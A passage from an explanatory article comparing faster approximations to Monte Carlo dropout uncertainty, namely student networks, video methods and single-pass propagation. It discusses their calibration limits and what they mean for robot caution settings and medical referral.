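The times come from different networks and computers, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The student and video rows both use SegNet on CamVid, and Shen and colleagues report a larger speed-up on this task from their student than from either the video method or Postels and colleagues' propagation.

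The student network has the strongest results on realistic images, but a team has to train it separately. A team that cannot retrain its dropout network could try propagation and check the results against a long sampling run before relying on them. The video method suits a camera that runs continuously, but not a single medical scan. A clinic rarely needs any of these methods, because it has time for the repeated passes. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, an introduction to the field from November 2026, still describes sampling as generally giving better estimates but requiring more computation.

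### A faster copy keeps the errors

Perfect propagation would give the same result as an unlimited number of dropout passes, including any errors. It would miss the same obstacles on unfamiliar road surfaces, and the spread of its predictions would be just as flat across the gaps in the training data that Djupskås and colleagues tested.

*Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reduces the computation needed to produce dropout uncertainty estimates but acknowledges that these estimates can be miscalibrated. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes them as less well calibrated than ensemble estimates. A student network's estimates can differ from its teacher's, as they did on Cityscapes, but they are not guaranteed to be better.

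A single-pass approximation can also add its own errors. On SegNet, the propagated variance was probably about 6% of the sampled variance, so the standard deviation was about a quarter of its sampled size. At that ratio, a robot that adds two sampled standard deviations to its predicted collision score would need to add about eight propagated ones to stay equally cautious. If an engineer switched methods without changing that setting, the robot would move faster and less carefully.

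None of these studies measured collisions, driver takeovers or the accuracy of diagnoses after referral to a doctor. Wieczorek and colleagues came closest to testing referral, but they used everyday photographs and did not test unfamiliar images. A driving test like the one suggested earlier for perception should also run each method on the same computer with 33 milliseconds per frame, and compare propagation with as many dropout passes as fit in that time.
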